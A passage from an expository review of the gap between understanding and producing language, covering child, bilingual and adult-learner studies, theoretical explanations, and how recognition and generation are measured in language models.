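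The norm group was also an imperfect match. No norms existed for three-year-olds learning German as a second language, so Keller and colleagues used those for monolingual German children aged 30 to 35 months. The bilingual children were about ten months older on average. The gap might have been different with norms for children their own age.

Gibson, Oller and colleagues (2012), in *The receptive-expressive gap in the vocabulary of young second-language learners*, tested kindergarten children who had spoken Spanish before they learned English, and found a large gap in Spanish and a small one in English. Most earlier studies had found a gap of at most half a standard deviation in bilingual children's second language, and often a larger one in the first language of immigrant children. The size of a bilingual child's gap can therefore differ between her two languages, and it may be larger in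 the one she learned first.

### People who understand a language but barely speak it

The gap is most extreme in people who grow up hearing a language at home and understand it but say almost nothing in it. Linguists call these people receptive bilinguals and the family language a heritage language. In 2011, Marina Sherkina-Lieber, Ana Pérez-Leroux and Alana Johns published a study of receptive bilinguals in Labrador, in eastern Canada, whose heritage language was Inuttitut, the local Inuit language. Inuttitut expresses much of its grammar within long words made of many parts, so someone who recognised only a few word stems would miss much of a sentence's meaning.

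The researchers could not learn much about the receptive bilinguals' grammar from their speech, so they used grammaticality judgments. The bilinguals noticed when a sentence broke the rules, but less reliably than fluent speakers did. The least proficient noticed only violations of the most basic rules. The receptive bilinguals therefore had real but incomplete knowledge of Inuttitut grammar that their speech did not reveal.

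Some of the usual measures of the gap are of little use for receptive bilinguals who say almost nothing in the language. Their ratio of words produced to words understood is close to zero whether they understand a few hundred words or several thousand. The delay between understanding and speaking can't be measured if they never start to speak. The best description of a receptive bilingual covers what she understands and what she can say separately.

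### Adults learning a language

For adult learners, researchers usually report productive vocabulary as a percentage of receptive vocabulary. Schmitt's *Size and Depth of Vocabulary Knowledge* (2014) reviews studies whose estimates range from 16 to 92 per cent. Some of this spread comes from differences between learners. In 1998 Batia Laufer and Sima Paribakht gave students of English in Israel and Canada the matching test and the fill-in-the-blank test that Nation and Laufer had developed. The results are counted in word families, each of which is a word together with its related forms, such as "joy", "joyful" and "joyfully". The Israeli students knew a little over 4,000 word families on the matching test and a little over 3,000 on the other, a ratio of 77 per cent. The students in Canada knew about 6,500 and 4,000, a ratio of 62 per cent. They could produce more English than the Israeli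 students, but their ratio was lower because they recognised so much more.

The gap also grew as the words became rarer. The two scores differed by 7 to 16 percentage points among the 2,000 most common words, and by about 55 points at the 10,000 level. A student who spends a summer reading novels may therefore lower her ratio without forgetting anything, because she learns to recognise rare words that she can't yet produce.

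*The Development of Passive and Active Vocabulary in a Second Language* (Laufer, 1998) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of learners who had studied English for six years with others who had studied it for seven. The seven-year group did much better on the matching test and somewhat better on the fill-in-the-blank test, so the gap between its two scores was wider. A third measure, based on the vocabulary learners chose to use in their own writing, showed no progress and did not correlate with the other two. The groups were made up of different learners, so they may have differed in more than a year of lessons. Even so, the change in the gap would have been much larger if production had been measured by the learners' writing instead of the fill-in-the-blank test.

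Other learners show much larger gaps. In a 2010 study of 100 Indian school pupils, which Schmitt also reviews, scores on the matching test were about five times those on the fill-in-the-blank test. Laufer and Goldstein compared how often learners could supply an English word with how often they could supply its meaning. The number of words supplied was 35 per cent of the number of meanings supplied at the 2,000 level, and 16 per cent at the 5,000 level. Both of Laufer and Goldstein's tests require recall, so the large gap did not come from guessing among options.

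### When a misspelt word counts

Stuart Webb thought that earlier comparisons had overstated the gap. Mochizuki's *Receptive and productive knowledge of frequent and infrequent vocabulary* describes Webb's objections to the studies that used the matching test and the fill-in-the-blank test. He objected that learners could guess, that the studies compared recognition with recall, that printed letters helped the learner, and that filling in a blank may require the right grammatical form.

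In *Receptive and Productive Vocabulary Sizes of L2 Learners*, Webb (2008) tested 83 Japanese university students on 180 English words, 60 from each of three frequency bands. In the receptive test, students saw an English word and wrote its meaning in Japanese. In the productive test, they saw the Japanese and wrote the English word, without being given its first letter. Each student took the receptive test on half the words and the productive test on the other half, so nobody could copy a spelling from the receptive test into the productive one.

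Webb scored the productive answers twice. Under strict scoring, only the correct spelling counted. Under lenient scoring, an answer with a minor spelling mistake also got full credit. The productive scores, as a share of the receptive scores, were these:

| Rank of the words by frequency | Correct spelling required | Minor mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 701 to 1,900 | 88% | 95% |
| 1,901 to 3,400 | 73% | 91% |
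| 3,401 to 6,600 | 65% | 94% |

With strict scoring, the shortfall in production rises from 12 per cent for the most common words to 35 per cent for the rarest. With lenient scoring, it is 5, 9 and 6 per cent, with no clear trend. Lenient scoring raises the ratio for all the words from 77 to 93 per cent. So the students could usually produce a rare word if they knew its meaning, but often could not spell it.

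Whether she should get credit depends on what the tester wants to know. The receptive test did not check whether she could spell the English word, because it was on the page. If the tester wants to know whether she can get from a meaning to the English word for it, lenient scoring is fairer, because spelling is a task demand that affects only the productive test. Her misspelled answer still shows only partial knowledge of the word. Someone hiring a translator would want the correct spelling, so strict scoring is better for that purpose.

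Webb's tests covered only the link between a word's form and its meaning, and he did not conclude from them that the gap between understanding and using words is generally small. He noted that the gap would probably have been larger if the tests had also required students to use the words grammatically and in natural combinations. A student who translates a word correctly may still write "make a photo". Webb also pointed out that Japanese students often memorise word lists in both directions, which is good preparation for a translation test. People who pick up a language by listening may have a larger gap even under lenient scoring.

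### Quoting a single figure

The measured gap can vary for the same people and the same words, depending on the test. Mochizuki tested 85 Japanese students of English on 125 words in four ways. On average, they could supply the English word for 50 of them when given its first letter, supply the Japanese meaning for 71, and pick the right meaning from five options for 107. Their productive score was therefore 71 per cent of their receptive score if the receptive test was recall, and 47 per cent if it was multiple choice. Correcting for guessing raises the second figure only to 49 per cent. The students took the multiple-choice tests last, after meeting the same words in the earlier ones, which may have raised their multiple-choice scores and exaggerated the difference between the two percentages.

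Two receptive tests can differ as much as a receptive test and a productive one. Schmitt describes a 2001 study in which Anne Vermeer gave 50 children two tests of Dutch words they heard. In one they chose from four pictures, and in the other they indicated the meaning themselves. Native speakers scored about twice as high on the picture test as on the other test, and children learning Dutch as a second language scored about four times as high. The gap between reception and production would therefore be very different depending on which receptive test was used.

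The choice of test words matters for adults as well as toddlers. In *Factors affecting foreign language learners' receptive and productive word knowledge*, Boone and De Wilde (2026) tested 529 Dutch-speaking students on recognising meanings and recalling words in English, French, German or Spanish. In French and German, students recognised a word's meaning more easily if the word resembled its Dutch equivalent, as German *Apfel* resembles *appel*. When students had to recall the foreign word, the only significant predictor in any of the four languages was how common that word was. A German test full of words like *Apfel* could therefore show a larger gap than one with few of them, for the same students.

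A percentage for the gap is hard to interpret without knowing the two tests, the words and the scoring rule behind it, and it applies to the kind of learner who took the tests. A report that learners can produce 77 per cent of the words they understand could describe Israeli students filling in blanks or Japanese students translating with perfect spelling. Neither figure would be a good guide for a teacher who wants to know which words her own pupils will use in an essay. Even the direction of the gap can depend on the tests. Schmitt cites a 1999 study by Rob Waring in which a difficult receptive test could produce lower scores than a relatively easy productive one.

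## Why comprehension usually comes first, and when it does not

Babies understand words before they can say them, and adults studying a foreign language recognise words that they can't produce in writing. An explanation that works for babies may not work for adults, so the comprehension–production gap probably has more than one cause. A full account also has to allow for cases where production is ahead of comprehension.

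### Difficulty saying the sounds

The simplest explanation is that speech is physically hard. A one-year-old may know the word "spoon" but be unable to form it with her tongue and lips. If that were the only cause, she would have trouble with the same sounds in every word, and the gap would close once she could speak clearly.

Children's mistakes often don't fit this pattern. Smolensky (1996), in *On the Comprehension/Production Dilemma in Child Language*, cites a boy who said "puggle" when he meant "puddle". He seemed unable to say "puddle", but he said it when he meant "puzzle". He also said "fick" for "thick" and "thick" for "sick". Smolensky adds that children can often imitate a sound pattern that they avoid in their own speech.

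D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, accept that immature control of the mouth explains part of the gap between comprehension and production in young children, but point out that adults have a gap too. Pronunciation also can't explain why language students do worse at producing words than at understanding them on written tests.

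### Weak memories of how words sound

A child may remember the sound of a word well enough to recognise it but not well enough to say it herself. Stokes and colleagues tested a version of this idea using a word's neighbours, the words that differ from it by one sound. "Cat" has many, including "hat", "cut" and "cap", while "foot" has few. Whenever a child hears a neighbour of "cat", she gets practice with the sounds the two words share. She should therefore remember "cat" better than "foot" and, if she understands both words, be more likely to say "cat".

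The 201 Dutch toddlers in the study followed this pattern. They were more likely to say a word they understood if it had many neighbours or was common in Dutch. The number of words related to it in meaning made no significant difference.

But the effect was small. By the study's estimates, a typical toddler has about an 88 per cent chance of saying a typical word she understands, and about a 91 per cent chance if the word has one standard deviation more neighbours than average. Neighbours, frequency and related meanings together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in which understood words the toddlers said. The study is decent evidence that sound patterns affect which words children say first, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

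Stokes and colleagues also describe experiments in which preschool children learned made-up words such as "dorb". The children could pick out the right word from several they heard, but couldn't say it when asked for the object's name. They may have remembered the word only roughly, or they may have remembered it well but been unable to retrieve it without hearing it.

### Choosing among thousands of words

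Retrieval is harder when there are more possibilities. D'Souza and colleagues give the example of a child looking at a golden retriever. She could call it a dog, a puppy, a pet or an animal, and has to find one of these among all the words she knows. When she hears "dog", she only has to work out which of the things around her the speaker means. In a picture test, she might have just four to choose from.

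If comprehension is easier because it involves choosing from fewer options, it should get worse as the number of options rises, and the gap between comprehension and production should shrink when neither test provides options. Researchers have tested this explanation on language models as well as people. Mochizuki's Japanese students understood fewer words when they had to supply the meanings themselves instead of picking from five options, and the gap shrank. But it didn't disappear, so having fewer options explains only part of comprehension's advantage.

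### Help from context

Listeners can often understand a sentence with only partial knowledge of its words or grammar, because the situation helps them. In 1975, Robin Chapman and Jon Miller had 15 children aged 20 to 32 months act out sentences with toys. Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers, in *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar*, give the results:

| Example | Correct |
|---|---|
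| The girl is hitting the car | 93.8% |
| The boy is hitting the girl | 66.5% |
| The car is hitting the boat | 65.2% |
| The car is hitting the boy | 50.1% |

All four sentences have the same grammar, so children relying on word order alone should have done about equally well on each. Instead, they got nearly every sentence right when a person was hitting a thing, and did no better than chance when a thing was hitting a person. They were evidently relying on their knowledge that people usually do the hitting.

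Most sentences that children hear describe likely events, so a child who understands little grammar will still understand most of what people say to her. Context gives her much less help with speaking. Seeing a girl hit a car may remind her of what happened, but she has to find the words and put them in order herself.

### What the learner has practised

People hear and read many more words than they say or write, and this difference in practice could itself cause a gap between understanding and producing. If the two are partly separate skills, each should improve most with its own kind of practice.

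Webb (2005), in *Receptive and Productive Vocabulary Learning*, compared two ways of learning English words. Japanese students either read three sentences containing a word, along with an explanation of it, or wrote a sentence using it. Webb then gave them a receptive and a productive test for each of five aspects of word knowledge, such as spelling and meaning. Students learned more from reading when both tasks took the same amount of time. When they had as long as each task needed, they spent longer on writing and learned more from it. A student with only ten minutes might therefore learn more by reading, even though writing a sentence is closer to what she will eventually have to do.

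A later study by Webb (2009) gives clearer evidence on the gap. Learners studied word pairs either receptively or productively. Receptive learning led to larger gains in receptive knowledge of meaning, while productive learning led to larger gains in productive knowledge of meaning and grammar, and in spelling on both the receptive and productive tests.

Practice sometimes improves only the skill practised. *Re-examining the effects of word writing on vocabulary learning* describes a 1987 study in which learners who copied out new words later recalled them better than learners who didn't, but only when the scoring required correct or nearly correct spelling. Copying improved their spelling, which they had practised, but made no difference under the most lenient scoring or on a matching test.

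### One grammar, two competitions

Suppose a girl says "ta" when she means "cat", but always understands "cat" when other people say it. If her grammar rules out words like "cat", it is hard to explain how she understands them. Linguists could say that she has one grammar for speaking and another for listening, or that her grammar is fine and something else goes wrong when she speaks. Smolensky showed that a single grammar can both turn "cat" into "ta" when she speaks and let her understand "cat" when she hears it.

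He used Optimality Theory, in which a grammar is a set of constraints ranked by importance. When constraints conflict, a speaker may break one to satisfy a more important one. The grammar compares candidates, each of which pairs a word stored in memory with a pronunciation. The candidate that does best on the top constraint wins, and a lower constraint matters only when candidates tie on every constraint above it.

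The girl's grammar needs only two constraints. "Structure" penalises difficult sound patterns, such as a "k" or a consonant at the end of a syllable. "Faithfulness" penalises any difference between the stored word and its pronunciation. She ranks Structure above Faithfulness. Here are three candidates, one of which involves a made-up word, "skatty":

| Stored word | Pronunciation | Structure | Faithfulness |
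|---|---|---|---|
| cat | "ta" | satisfied | broken |
| cat | "cat" | broken | satisfied |
| skatty | "cat" | broken | broken |

When the girl wants to say "cat", the stored word is fixed and the pronunciations compete, so she compares the first two rows. "Ta" wins because it satisfies Structure. When she hears "cat", the pronunciation is fixed and the stored words compete, so she compares the last two rows. Both break Structure, which leaves Faithfulness to decide, and she correctly understands "cat". The pairing that won when she was speaking isn't a candidate now, because nobody has said "ta". In general:

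production(word) = the best pairing among all those that contain this word

comprehension(sound) = the best pairing among all those that contain this sound

The same ranking implies that if an adult says "ta", the girl won't take it to mean "cat", because a stored word "ta" would match the sound more faithfully. Children do sometimes behave this way. In 1960, Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who called his toy fish a "fis" but objected when an adult called it that.

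Comprehension also helps the girl learn to speak. When she hears "cat" and understands it, she has an example of how the word should sound. If her grammar would produce something else, she can lower the constraint responsible, which is Structure. Once Structure ranks below Faithfulness, she says "cat".

Smolensky's argument proves that a single grammar can produce the gap, but not that children have a grammar of this kind. He took the low initial ranking of Faithfulness from earlier work on child language and did not test it on children himself. The account also better explains why a child says a word wrongly than why she doesn't say it at all. A girl who understands "ladder" but says nothing when she sees one may have trouble retrieving the word, and retrieval isn't part of the grammar.

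### A network with two maps

D'Souza and colleagues built a computer model that develops a gap between comprehension and production, even though it has no grammar and no difficulty pronouncing words. It has two maps, one for spoken words and one for objects, each a grid of 144 units. Each unit stores a list of ten numbers, and each spoken word or object is also represented by a list of ten numbers. When the model receives an item, the unit with the closest match shifts its numbers toward the item's, and so do the units around it. After many repetitions, similar items activate the same part of a map, so different dogs end up close together. When units on the two maps are active at the same time, the links between them grow stronger.

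The researchers trained the model on 20 artificial words, with eight versions of each spoken word and eight examples of each object. To test comprehension, they gave it a spoken word and checked whether the links activated the right object. To test production, they gave it an object and checked for the right word.

They made the objects vary much more than the spoken words, because two dogs usually differ more in appearance than two people's pronunciations of "dog" differ in sound. The standard deviation was 0.25 around each typical object and 0.05 around each typical word. The versions of a spoken word therefore activated only a few units, while the examples of an object activated units across more of the map. An unusual dog might activate a unit with only a weak link to the word "dog". Comprehension, which starts from the word, was consistently better than production, which starts from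 the object.

The model is good evidence that this difference in variation can cause a gap. It is weaker evidence that the difference does so in children, since D'Souza and colleagues kept these two values because they reliably gave comprehension the advantage.

They also studied children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes particular difficulty with visual and spatial tasks. Parents of 67 such children, aged from seven months to six years, completed a checklist of 418 words. The researchers used data from 1,210 typically developing children to work out how many words a child would be expected to say, given how many she understood. Of the 67 children, 47 said more words than expected, compared with 9 of 27 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 15 with fragile X syndrome, another genetic condition.

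The gap was therefore smaller than usual in the children with Williams syndrome. But the study could not have found production ahead of comprehension, because its scoring excluded words that a child said but did not understand. In earlier research, parents had reported that their children used many such words.

The researchers tried 17 altered versions of the model to see what might reduce the gap. Only one both learned more slowly than the original and had a significantly smaller gap. It had smaller maps and noisier input, and on the object map, the units around the best match no longer adjusted properly. As a result, the model stored each dog separately instead of grouping dogs together. Its gap was about half the original size because comprehension had fallen about four times as much as production. The result fits what doctors know about vision in Williams syndrome, but finding one match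 among 17 attempts is less convincing than predicting it in advance.

### Word order in two-year-olds

The children in Chapman and Miller's experiment also did better at producing word order than at understanding it. When they described one doll hitting another, they used the right word order about 84 per cent of the time, for example by saying "boy hit girl" or just "hit girl". When they had to act out a sentence they heard, such as "The boy is hitting the girl", they were right about 67 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time in either task, so it doesn't explain the difference.

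Hendriks and colleagues explain it with two ranked constraints, much as Smolensky explained the ordinary gap. One is that the subject comes before the object, and the other is that the subject is more animate than the object, as a person is more animate than a car. English-speaking adults rank word order first, but Hendriks and colleagues propose that young children rank animacy first.

A child who hears "The car is hitting the boy" has to work out who is hitting whom, and the animacy constraint favours the reading in which the boy hits the car. If she wrongly ranks that constraint above word order, she misunderstands the sentence. She can still say it correctly with the same ranking. When she describes a car she has just watched hit a boy, she already knows who did what, and every sentence she could use does equally badly on animacy, so word order determines which one she says.

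This explanation correctly predicts which sentences children find easiest and hardest to understand, but not how often they get them right. With animacy ranked first, it predicts that children will always reverse "The car is hitting the boy" and never reverse a sentence about two people. In fact, they reversed the car sentence only half the time and sentences about two people a third of the time. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that children were also influenced by what they could see and what they knew about the world.

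### Turkish verb endings

A reverse gap in Turkish lasts much longer. Turkish past-tense verbs have an ending that shows how the speaker knows what happened. *Geldi* means that someone came and the speaker saw it, while *gelmiş* means that the speaker inferred it or heard about it.

*Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology* (Ünal and Papafragou, 2016) tested how well children aged three to six use these endings. The children watched a puppet theatre and described what happened. Sometimes they saw the whole event. At other times, the curtains closed on a puppet holding an empty balloon and opened again on a full one, so they had to infer that the puppet had blown it up. Excluding descriptions in other tenses, the children used the direct ending for 86 to 100 per cent of the events they had seen, depending on age group, and the indirect ending for 72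 to 93 per cent of those they had inferred.

To test comprehension, Ünal and Papafragou showed other children of the same ages videos of both versions of an event. The experimenter then described one version, and the child had to work out which one from the verb ending. Adults did this well, but all three age groups of children performed at chance. The children had no such trouble when the experimenter named an object in one of the videos instead.

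The task may have been too demanding, so the researchers tried simpler ones. In one, two puppets described the same event with different endings, and the child chose the puppet that "said it better". The children still did no better than chance. In the last experiment, the researchers removed the endings and asked some children which of two puppets would know about an action, and others which of two videos contained the action. Children were right 61 per cent of the time about the puppets and 73 per cent of the time about the videos.

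Ünal and Papafragou conclude that children find it hard to reason about other people's evidence. A girl choosing between *geldi* and *gelmiş* only has to know how she herself found out, but when she hears one of them, she has to consider how the speaker found out. The experiments support this conclusion fairly well, though most of the age groups had only about a dozen children.

The children must have understood something about the endings, since they learned them from other people's speech. *Children's understanding of source reliability and knowledge generalizability from grammatical cues* cites research in which children trusted information from a speaker's direct experience more than hearsay. Those studies compared direct experience with hearsay, not inference, so they don't contradict Ünal and Papafragou's results. But they suggest that a child who can't match a verb ending to a video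 may still use such endings when deciding whom to believe.

### Pronouns, and problems with the test

Young children rarely confuse "her" and "herself" when they speak, but they do when they listen. *Children's Understanding of Principle B in ACD Constructions* (Kiguchi and Thornton, 2002) reports that five-year-olds in a 1990 study by Yu-Chin Chien and Kenneth Wexler accepted "Mama Bear is washing her" about half the time when Mama Bear was washing herself.

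One possible reason is that listeners have to consider what the speaker could have said instead. An adult reasons, without noticing, that the speaker would have said "herself" if Mama Bear were washing herself. A child may not yet be able to do this. When she speaks, she doesn't need to, because she already knows whom she means and only has to choose the right word.

The test may also make comprehension look worse than it is, because the correct answer is "no", and Kiguchi and Thornton note that children generally find it easier to agree than to disagree. But a tendency to say yes can't be the whole explanation. The same five-year-olds rejected "Every bear is washing her" about 85 per cent of the time when the bears were washing themselves. Kiguchi and Thornton found a similar result with more complicated sentences, such as "DW picked him the same book that Kermit did". In their story, DW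 chose Kermit the same book that he had chosen for himself, which isn't what the sentence means. Fifteen children aged four and five heard four such sentences each, and rejected 50 of the 60. They seem to have known the rule for pronouns, so their trouble with Mama Bear must come from something else.

Spenader, Smits and Hendriks (2008), in *Coherent discourse solves the pronoun interpretation problem*, tested 83 Dutch children aged four to six, who produced pronouns better than they understood them. But when the person the pronoun referred to was clearly the topic of the sentence, the children no longer had trouble understanding it. A researcher who had used only sentences without a clear topic would have underestimated what the children could understand.

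Spenader and colleagues consider their results compatible with a grammar that works differently for speakers and listeners, and did not conclude that the reverse gap was just a product of the test. A clear topic may help children identify whom the pronoun refers to without having to work out what else the speaker might have said. If so, comprehension is harder without a clear topic in everyday conversation as well as in the laboratory.

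A different kind of test can also change the result. Ünal and Papafragou describe research in which English-speaking children could add the "-s" in "she runs" to new verbs by the age of two or three, but didn't reliably use it to tell whether a subject was singular until after five. In another study, 19-month-olds were already sensitive to this "-s" in a test that measured head turns while they listened. But a baby can notice that "she run" sounds odd without knowing that "-s" marks number, so this test shows only partial knowledge.

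### One body of knowledge or two skills

Most of these explanations treat comprehension and production as two ways of using the same knowledge. Smolensky does so explicitly, as do Hendriks and colleagues, by using a single set of ranked constraints for both speaker and listener. D'Souza and colleagues' model uses the same two maps to go from a word to an object and from an object to a word. The explanations based on pronunciation and on choosing among many words also assume that the child has the knowledge she needs but has trouble turning it into a spoken word.

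A child may understand a word she can't yet produce because her memory of its sound is weak or because context helps her understand it. In both cases, comprehension and production rely on the same knowledge, but that knowledge is incomplete. She may pass the comprehension test because it requires less knowledge than the production test. A hint might not be enough for her to say the word, because she still has more to learn about it.

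Only the practice explanation treats understanding and producing as partly separate skills. On this view, a learner could know everything she needs to about a word and still need practice producing it. The Turkish results also point to a separate skill, reasoning about another person's evidence, which listeners need but speakers don't.

Webb's 2009 results suggest that understanding and producing words are overlapping but distinct skills. They overlap because practice at producing words improved the learners' receptive knowledge of spelling. They are distinct because the direction of practice affected which kind of knowledge of meaning improved most.

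## What recognising and producing mean for a language model

Most explanations of the human gap between comprehension and production do not apply to language models. Children have to learn to move their tongues to speak, and they hear far more words than they say. A language model has no speech movements to learn, and it uses probabilities from the same weights to score a sentence and to write one. A gap can still appear because different tests use these probabilities in different ways.

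### One set of probabilities, two results

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options a probability of 0.005. The other 0.965 goes to everything else it might write. As in the puzzle about the coat and the chair, the model picks the right answer every time when forced to choose among the four options, but writes it in only 2 per cent of samples when answering freely.

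The tester can also let the model try more than once. If the right answer has probability p, the chance that k independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one right answer in k samples) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 18 per cent for 10 samples and 87 per cent for 100. How useful the second figure is depends on whether the right answers can be identified. For many coding problems, a program can check each sample and find a right answer if there is one. A user without such a check has to pick out the right answers, on average about two, from among the hundred.

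Some testers don't sample and instead have the program take the most probable token at each step. Suppose every answer is a single token and the right one has a probability of 0.02. The model then always gives the right answer if every other token is less probable, and never gives it if some other token has a probability of 0.03.

The same probabilities can also produce a reverse gap. Suppose there are ten ways to write the right answer, such as "$1.50" and "a dollar and a half", each with a probability of 0.08, and one way to write the tempting wrong answer, with a probability of 0.1. The model writes a right answer 80 per cent of the time. But a tester who compares only one of the right wordings with the wrong answer records a failure, because 0.08 is less than 0.1. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, so Hu and Frank compared the average log probability per token in their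 puzzles about prices.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a general link between the two kinds of error. It treats a base model as a judge of statements by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The judge faces a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training text and half false ones drawn at random. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

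errors in generating ≥ 2 × errors in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training text and in the model's own output. The main reason is simple. Every false statement that passes as valid has a probability above 1/|E|, so these statements take up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of the false statements.

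Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays. If δ is also close to zero, a model that misjudges 20 per cent of claims about birthdays will get nearly 40 per cent wrong when it generates them. The inequality doesn't guarantee that a model that judges claims well will also generate them well, as the answer with a probability of 0.02 shows.

### What each test asks for

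Testers have five main ways to find out what a model knows:

| Test | What the tester looks at | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | The probabilities of two sentences | Predict text as usual |
| Trained classifier | Numbers inside the model as it processes a sentence | Process text as usual |
| Judgment in words | A reply such as "Yes" or "No" | Interpret the question, judge, and reply in the right form |
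| Multiple choice | The letter of an option | Compare the options and reply with a letter |
| Free generation | Whatever the model writes | Find the answer and write it without options |

A model passes a minimal-pair test if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. This resembles a receptive test, because the tester supplies both sentences. But the model would use the same probabilities to write the sentences, so the test is neither purely receptive nor purely productive.

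The classifier, often called a probe, is the closest equivalent to watching where a baby looks, since the model doesn't have to give an answer. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The tester collects the activations for sentences already labelled right or wrong, and trains the classifier, a small separate program, to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the difference.

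*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in 17 languages, using minimal pairs, probes and questions in words. In one pair, the first sentence said that a toaster is used for heating food, and the second said the same of a coffee maker. The probe results correlated highly with the comparisons of probabilities. The model scored high only on pairs in which the wrong item was unrelated to the right one, such as a wren instead of a coffee maker. The choice of wrong options therefore matters here as much as it does in a child's picture test.

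Probes measure competence directly, according to He and colleagues, but van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons for caution. A powerful probe may learn the task from its labelled examples instead of finding the answer in the model. The model may also not use the information that a probe finds. Researchers can check the second point by changing the model's activations. In a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, researchers found an encoding of the board and edited it, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the encoded board than a probe's score alone.

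### Why a judgment in words is partly production

In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy distinguished measuring a model's probabilities from asking it for a judgment. A tester can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the tester can quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities as in the first.

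Asking a language model whether a sentence is grammatical involves more steps than comparing the probabilities it gives to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned about grammatical agreement to the quoted words, and express the result as a reply, which is production. The probability of "yes" depends on what tends to follow questions of that kind as well as on the grammar of the quoted sentence. A model that says yes to everything may still give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, much as a child who always agrees with a puppet may understand what it says.

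*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* reports how six models did on both kinds of test. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and the other three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. In one task, the models had to choose between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". In others, they had to predict the last word of a sentence or judge pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

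Probabilities nearly always did at least as well as judgments. Models judged more accurately when given both sentences at once than when given one at a time. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a failed judgment does not show that a model lacks a grammatical rule, though other researchers had been drawing that inference. The size of the penalty is out of date because the models are old and the prompts included no worked examples, but the reasoning about the extra steps still applies.

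The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a person may correct a slip with more time, but a model's probabilities depend entirely on its weights and the preceding text, so its failures are failures of competence rather than slips. Hu and Levy replied that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or when they write out their reasoning first. Katzir is right that the weights don't change, but the examples and reasoning change the preceding text, and a failure after one text doesn't show what the same weights would do after another.

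Later work tested much larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods in 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, and those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. Both methods were accurate, but they often went wrong on different sentences. Their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

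Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's judgments reflect its own probabilities. They compared each model with others, including some with the same design and training but a different random starting point. A model's judgments predicted the probabilities of these closely matched models about as well as they predicted its own. This null result cannot rule out a small effect, but it makes it hard to treat a model's judgment of a sentence as a readout of the probabilities it would use to write that sentence.

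### How the penalty changes with size

If asking questions in words and requiring free writing add task demands, they should lower scores more for weaker models, as they do for younger children. Hu and Frank were the first to test this systematically in language models, using 13 base models from five families with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

They compared writing an answer with choosing one by probability, using digit-grid puzzles and trick questions like the one about the coat and the chair. They also compared a judgment in words with a direct measurement of probability, using the last words of short passages and pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They measured most of the gaps in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct. On this scale, going from 90 to 95 per cent is a larger gain than going from 50 to 55.

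The less demanding test generally gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models grew. This link with size was statistically significant for the digit puzzles, the last words and the grammar pairs, but not for the trick questions. The Pythia family of models showed little change with size on several tasks. Larger models did no better on the trick questions, because they strongly favoured the tempting answer. Smaller models slightly favoured the right answer over the tempting one, but mostly wrote something else.

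Hu and Frank then tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On both tasks they tried, the model did better on the less demanding test early in training, and its results on the more demanding test caught up later. A researcher using only the demanding test would have concluded that the model gained the ability later than it did.

Part of the first comparison has the same weakness as the 1963 experiment on children. A model that knows nothing scores about 50 per cent when choosing between two answers and close to zero when writing its own. If it writes the right answer 1 per cent of the time, the gap is 4.6 in log odds. A good model that scores 95 per cent when choosing and 90 per cent when writing has a gap of 0.7. The gap therefore shrinks as models improve, even though the first model had no ability that the harder test could fail to show. Hu and Frank did not correct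 for guessing. The second comparison is better evidence, because guessing scores 50 per cent on both grammar tests and close to zero on both tests of last words.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found that measuring a model's probabilities can itself impose a task demand. The experiment tested whether models know where to put emphasis. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. It tested 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters on 282 such pairs, with the emphasis marked by capitals, bold, italics or similar.

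Every model beat chance when judged by the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. When asked which sentence was better, small models did poorly and larger ones improved, as Hu and Frank would have predicted. But some of the larger models did far better when asked than when judged by probabilities. The best result, 95.3 per cent, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose.

Pasternak suggests that models seldom write words in bold or capitals without a reason, so both sentences have low probabilities and comparing them is unreliable. When the sentences are part of the question, it doesn't matter that the model would be unlikely to write them. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Scores fell on both tests, but fell more on the one that used probabilities. The number of cases in which choosing in words was significantly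 better rose from five to twelve.

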